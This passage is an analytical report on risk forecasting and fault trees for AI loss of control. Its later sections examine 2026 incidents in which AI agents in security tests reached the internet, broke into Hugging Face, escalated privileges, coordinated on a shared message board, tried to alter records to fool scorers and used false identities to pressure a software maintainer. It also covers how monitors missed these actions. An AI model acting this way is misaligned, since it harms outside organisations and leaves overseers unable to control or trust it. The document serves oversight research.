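Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 misses to two faults. The scanner had failed to report the weakness that the attackers used on any of these machines. And MulVAL's rules assumed that an attack from another machine gives only limited access, when all the weaknesses that the scanner had missed could give full control at once. They then corrected the input and the rules in turn:

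| Correction | Successful attacks predicted, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Add the weaknesses that the scanner missed | 13 |
| Also correct the level of access that they give | 40 |

The last row is a diagnosis made in hindsight rather than a forecast, because Sommestad and Sandström knew which weaknesses to add only after attackers had used them. They also tried keeping the rule unchanged and counting any access as enough. This also caught all 40 attacks, but it labelled attacks on the vast majority of the untouched machines as possible. Warning about every machine would be right 20% of the time, which is no better than picking machines at random.

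Calibration alone would not have helped the defender choose which machine to fix first, because a forecaster could have matched the overall frequency exactly by giving each of the 199 machines a 20% chance.

At least 18 of the 34 misses had the same cause. A single unreported weakness let the attackers into 24 machines, and MulVAL predicted only six successes in all. Because these misses were not independent, the result is less precise than 199 separate tests would be. One gap in the input can produce many confident errors, and leaving one shared password out of an inventory of the coding agent's access could have the same effect.

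Sommestad and Sandström defend the test against the objection that it mainly evaluated the scanner. They point out that supporters of attack graphs recommend them because scanners can supply the input, and that earlier work had found that scanners detect only about half of the weaknesses in a network. The machines were also unusually out of date, so their weaknesses were well known, which should have made prediction easier. Sommestad and Sandström still urge caution about a single test with one tool, one scanner and two teams, and they expect the tool to give correct answers when its input is correct.

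### Severity scores and forecasts of attacks

Security teams more often rank weaknesses individually, without a graph. The usual tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of each known software weakness from 0 to 10. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested whether the severe weaknesses are the ones criminals use. The study used a design from medicine, where researchers compare patients with similar healthy people, and treated weaknesses that somebody had attacked as the patients.

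"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that fixing a software weakness just because its severity score is high is no better than choosing at random. A published, working demonstration of an attack was a much better sign of danger, and an attack being sold by criminals was a better sign still. Severity scores describe how bad an attack would be and how easy it looks, but criminals need only a few methods that work and ignore most of the rest.

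The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a known weakness in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes an estimate for each known weakness every day. A statistical model trained on records of past attempts produces the estimates. Version 4 came out in March 2025.

FIRST compared the two systems on about 139,000 weaknesses in October 2023, when version 3 was in use. Attackers went on to use 2.8% of them in the following 30 days:

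| Rule for what to fix | Share of all weaknesses selected | Share of attacked ones caught | Share of selected ones attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Forecast of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule identified more of the attacked weaknesses than the forecast did, mainly because it selected more than half of the list. Only 4% of its selections were attacked, against 2.8% for a random choice, which fits Allodi and Massacci's findings. The forecast identified nearly two-thirds of the attacked weaknesses with about a twentieth of the work that the severity rule required.

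These figures measure how well the model ranks weaknesses. Calibration is just as easy to check, by taking the weaknesses with forecasts near 10% and counting how many of them attackers used within the month. If the share is 3% or 30%, the developers find out in weeks and can retrain the model. Brown and Cox's objection that adversaries read forecasts and respond applies here too, but frequent updates may let the model adjust.

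The forecast, though, covers only attempts that somebody's sensors detect, anywhere in the world. It doesn't estimate whether an attempt would succeed on one company's network or where the intruder could go next. Attack graphs are meant to predict both, but their predictions are much harder to score.

### Counting nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineering has the longest record of combining small probabilities into an overall estimate. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees and event trees (diagrams that follow an accident forwards from its first failure) to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

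By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so that estimate implies about 0.7 core melts. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | About 1 in 3,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, one each | 3 | About 1 in 4,800 |
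| Every reactor that melted at those three sites | 5 | About 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus four partial melts between 1966 and 1980 | 9 | About 1 in 1,600 |

All four rates are about 4 to 12 times the estimate. But the study analysed American reactors, so only the top row tests the estimate directly. Over about 3,500 American reactor-years, the estimate implies a 16% chance of at least one core melt, so a single accident is not very surprising. If the estimate applied worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%.

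Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, argues that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates with high confidence, even if safety standards varied between places and periods. Defenders of the estimates can reply that Chernobyl's design was never used in the West, that some of the early partial melts happened in small or experimental reactors, and that operators made changes after each accident.

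There is also a dispute over whether to count the Fukushima meltdowns as one event or three, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. Counting them as three independent events overstates the evidence that meltdowns are frequent, but counting them as one understates the harm and hides the shared cause, which a calculation for a single reactor would leave out.

The study was better at identifying how accidents could happen than at estimating how often they would. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. A company could therefore have used the study to decide which kinds of failure to investigate.

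### The Space Shuttle's changing odds

NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger on the 25th flight in 1986 and Columbia on the 113th in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

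One accident was enough to choose between views that far apart. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is:

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 0.99999^{25} \approx 0.00025$$

The loss of Challenger was almost 900 times more likely under the engineers' estimate of the risk than under the managers'. That one loss was not enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 50, and even the shuttle's complete flight record is hardly enough.

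NASA took probabilistic risk assessment more seriously after the Challenger accident. A 1995 assessment put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 140 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger, through Columbia's last, was about 47%, so the Columbia accident does not contradict the estimate.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, Thigpen and colleagues, 2011) recalculated the risk per flight at different dates, using what NASA had learned by the end of the programme. It put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If 1 in 10 is right, NASA had an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. The managers could have taken those 24 successes, which were mostly luck, as support for their figure.

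The recalculation also found that the risk hardly fell over those first 25 flights. It later fell in steps, after accidents revealed its causes. More flights alone did not make the Shuttle safer, because near-misses did not lead anyone to fix the main problems. Hamlin and colleagues already knew about both accidents, so their figures explain the record in hindsight rather than predict it.

### Conditions that loss of control lacks

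Forecasts of software attacks can improve because the events repeat, the outcomes are clear and the results arrive quickly. Forecasters have thousands of exploited vulnerabilities to learn from, a fixed 30-day forecast period and a new score every day. The Space Shuttle's 135 flights also had clear outcomes, but its two losses were 17 years apart. Nuclear power has thousands of reactor-years of operation but only a handful of core meltdowns, and people still disagree about which to count.

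Loss of control has none of these advantages at the root of the tree. There are no catastrophic cases to count, and people disagree about what would qualify as one. A narrow root such as $G$ removes much of that disagreement, but there are still no events to count.

Repeated runs of an agent provide fewer independent trials than their number suggests. If runs were independent, about 1,600 without an escape would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of escape per run is below the tree's 0.0019. A large company could collect that many in a day. But copies of a model share M, so those runs provide little evidence about how often models have a harmful goal. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one model in ten has such a goal, the company would need 29 separately trained models, none with a harmful goal, and a reliable way to verify this.

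Predictions about AI agents are also hard to check against outcomes. Developers replace their models within months, so results for one model may arrive after the company has moved to the next. The loss of a Shuttle was obvious, but an agent may hide its behaviour, and a month of successful concealment looks the same as a month in which nothing happened.

Events lower in the tree recur, so a company can check its forecasts of them against its logs. It can forecast, for example, how many forbidden actions its agents will attempt next month, what share of planted misbehaviour its monitor will miss, and how long staff will take to pause an agent. A year of such comparisons would show whether its analysts are overconfident and which leaves they misjudge. It would not test the gates or reveal routes missing from the tree, and MulVAL's worst errors were attacks that its graph had ruled out.

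## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside organisations during security tests. All three had reduced the usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Nobody permanently lost control of an AI system, but the incidents show which steps of a threat model happened, and an analyst can compare those steps with what people had written beforehand.

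### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into software. Each agent should have worked alone, with no internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a highly capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these stages:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
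|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages during training, and in some cases reached the internet | A team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
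| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained further rights inside OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of their attack only by investigating an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI.

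METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), co-written by a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

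OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and in August it found a fourth that dated from January. According to the model's instructions in each case, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

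Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access open. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within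 about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

### Which leaves occurred

The coding agent's root, $G$, requires an unauthorised process to run for 30 days. That did not happen in any of the incidents. At OpenAI, only 12 days passed between the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and staff stopping the tests. Several of the leaves did occur, however:

| Leaf | What happened |
|---|---|
| M: the agent's goal | Agents exceeded their authority to finish assigned tasks, with no sign of wanting autonomy for its own sake |
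| R1: assigned compute | OpenAI had given some agents enough to run for days |
| R2: paid compute | Claude Mythos 5 looked for money, though not to buy compute, and failed to get it |
| R3: compute from a person | Did not occur |
| Compute taken from someone else's machine | OpenAI's agents used an outside customer's environment as a base |
| S1: monitoring fails | For 11 days at OpenAI in July, three days at AISI, and about seven months in Anthropic's January case |
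| S2: human review fails | OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble before the attack and let the tests continue or restart |

The tree fits less well in two other ways. First, it describes a single agent, but METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

Second, the end state requires a process that keeps running, but an agent's access can continue after every process has stopped. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator rights. At AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had created. An analyst can catch this by changing the end state to "the agent's access has lasted 30 days", whether or not anything has run continuously.

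### A motive that tests for autonomy would miss

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to the program that would score their work or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

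Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. As in the Tencent experiments, a company that tested only for hidden goals could have estimated M, and therefore $P(G)$, to be close to zero.

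The remedy is to put two motives under an OR gate. Suppose the chance that an agent wants autonomy is one in 1,000. Suppose also that a fifth of its tasks are impossible, and that it breaks out of bounds on one in ten of those. Then:

$$P(M) = 1 - (1 - 0.001)(1 - 0.2 \times 0.1) \approx 0.021$$

That is 21 times the estimate based on autonomy alone. The leaf's original wording, "a goal that leads it to do so", is broad enough to cover both motives. MATRA already draws trees for accidents that involve no attacker.

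Each motive also needs its own estimate for S1. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data were interested in altering the records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human notice. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning should therefore catch such agents more often than agents that are hiding from their developers.

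The incident also links the leaves in a way the tree does not show. During part of the research model's training by OpenAI, agents could use the unintended message board and internet access, and some of the training rewarded such behaviour. Over one training run, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply. A safeguard failure in May might therefore have made M more likely in July.

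### Safeguards that failed for the same reason

The single decision to measure the models' full abilities removed several protections at once. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce the rate at which it compromised infrastructure more than 100-fold. If testing without them makes the behaviour 100 times as likely and also removes a monitor that misses 30% of cases, the risk rises by a factor of $100 / 0.3 \approx 333$. An analyst who changed only one of these two leaves in the attack tree would miss most of the increase.

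At OpenAI, the agents also shared one internal service, which gave them a way to communicate and a way out. At Anthropic, one outside partner had built all four tests. OpenAI concludes that companies need overlapping safeguards that are independent of each other.

A less obvious shared cause in the Claude Mythos 5 incident was the model's false conclusion that everything was simulated. The model used it to justify the attack, and it also caused one of Anthropic's monitors, run on the incident afterwards, to flag few of the model's actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of them when it was given the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when it wasn't.

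### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the right test. The failure was in deciding how to respond. On 5 July, staff found evidence of a serious compromise and fixed part of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages between agents were. Another team at the company had seen such messages in May.

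At OpenAI, an alert had no effect until a person acted on it, so a failure of either safeguard was enough and the tree for $G$ would need an OR gate there. With the invented failure rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that nobody stops the agent is then:

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

The original AND gate gives only 0.06. AISI's response also depended on people, but its team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. AISI's weakness was relying on general security monitoring, which detected nothing for three days, instead of a monitor built to track the test as it ran.

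Anthropic had no alert to act on. US congressman Greg Casar asked the company whether anyone had seen unusual activity before it began its review on 23 July. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) writes that Anthropic did not answer, so it is unclear whether detection was the only thing that failed in its case.

### What people had written before July

Parts of the sequence appear in earlier documents:

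| Document | Relevant part | Likelihood or level |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum's fault tree (2016) | Containment fails | No probability |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards | No threshold |
| Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) | A model runs without permission, inside or outside the company | "Very low but not negligible" for misalignment risk as a whole |

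None of these three entries describes hundreds of agents attacking another company to pass a test. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic harm from its own models, so the attack by OpenAI's agents does not contradict it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published seven weeks before the attack, came closer to predicting it. The report found that on hard tasks agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively. This describes the conditions that led to July's events well, but the report did not forecast a break-in.

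The organisations running the tests were surprised. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports, but writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. AISI had not expected such severe behaviour. Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI may each have had more accurate private forecasts.

A threat model deserves credit as a prediction only if it gives a date, a specific event and a probability. Suppose in June one analyst had given a 30% chance that a developer's agents would break into another company within a year, and a second had given 1%. The attack would favour the first analyst's model over the second's by 30 to 1. Someone who had only listed the event as possible would get no credit, because the list would have been equally consistent with a year without such an attack.

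It is much easier to fit a tree to the incidents afterwards. If a tree was drawn after July, as the coding agent's was, its matching leaves should not count in its favour. The same applies to the attacks that MulVAL matched only after correction.

The same caution applies to new safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested theirs on the incidents that had prompted them. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents.

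Tests of systems that Anthropic had built for other purposes are more informative. It ran two of them on its first three incidents:

| Incident | Classifier that reviews actions in its coding product | Monitor for sabotage and recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have flagged it |
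| Internal research model | Would have blocked only 7% of actions | Would have flagged it |

Each system did badly on one incident, but not the same one. Three cases are too few to show that the two systems fail independently, but they are a reason to use both.

### How nuclear regulators analyse near misses

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Nuclear regulators have a method for working out how close an incident came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

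A near miss is therefore a partial run through an event tree. As NRC (1999) explains, the analyst maps the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model. Those failures now count as certain. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, since it might have failed on another day. The result is the conditional core damage probability:

$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{the event and failures that occurred})$$

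The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) usually counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For a fault that has not yet disrupted the plant, such as a broken backup pump, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised that probability while it lasted. Analysts also look for periods when separate faults overlapped, because each may look harmless alone.

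The highest figure on the NRC's list is 0.4, for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 that an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle. The list gives 0.001 for an event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The programme did not exist in 1977, so this figure was calculated later and, like the coding agent's tree, is not a prediction. But the first steps of the Three Mile Island accident had already happened at Davis-Besse, and people could have learned from them.

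The same calculation is possible for the coding agent. Suppose an analyst treats the July attack as a precursor to $G$ and counts M and the compute as having occurred. This probably overstates the danger, because agents that wanted to pass a test might have stopped when it ended. Only the safeguards are left, and they keep their original, invented failure rates:

| How the safeguards are related | Chance of $G$ after the event |
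|---|---|
| Either can stop the agent, and they fail independently | 0.06 |
| Either can stop the agent, but both use the same activity record | 0.12 |
| Both have to work | 0.44 |

Before the event, $P(G)$ was 0.0019. How close the miss was depends mainly on how the safeguards are related. OpenAI's response in June supports the last row.

The analogy is limited because the NRC excludes security-related reports from the programme. Its method works best when nobody responds to one failure by deliberately causing another, but an agent that has got past one safeguard may look for a weakness in the next.

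### What the incidents can and cannot change

The incidents should considerably change any estimate that assumes current agents could not break into a well-defended company, or would not try unless told to. Estimates also should not treat agents that can communicate as independent, because more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack.

The incidents are also evidence about how people respond. Suppose an analyst was evenly split between two views of OpenAI's staff, that they recognise a serious warning 80% of the time or only 20% of the time. They missed the full significance of three warnings before the attack, in May, June and early July. If these were independent, the probability of the pessimistic view rises to:

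$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.98$$

If all three misses had one cause, such as information not reaching the right people, they count as one miss and the probability is only 0.8. The remedy would also differ, because training staff to read alerts would not help if the alerts never reached them.

Getting a rate from these incidents is much harder. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real systems in six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. The first rate is more than 1,900 times the second, mainly because the models, tasks and searches differed. AISI's 10 runs were also not independent, since some agents reused what others had left behind. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where more safeguards are active.

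The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can calculate trends because it knows how many reactors are running and receives a steady flow of reports. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which analysts screened out 141 and examined 24 in more detail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 AI agent incidents and wants companies to track them systematically. Without the number of runs, that count cannot show whether agents are becoming safer. It could rise even if behaviour improves, because companies may be searching harder for incidents.

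The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July. In Anthropic's simulated version of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real case could be lower or higher.

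The incidents are weakest as evidence about agents that hide from people. METR saw little sign of such hiding at OpenAI, but its three investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and only six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed.
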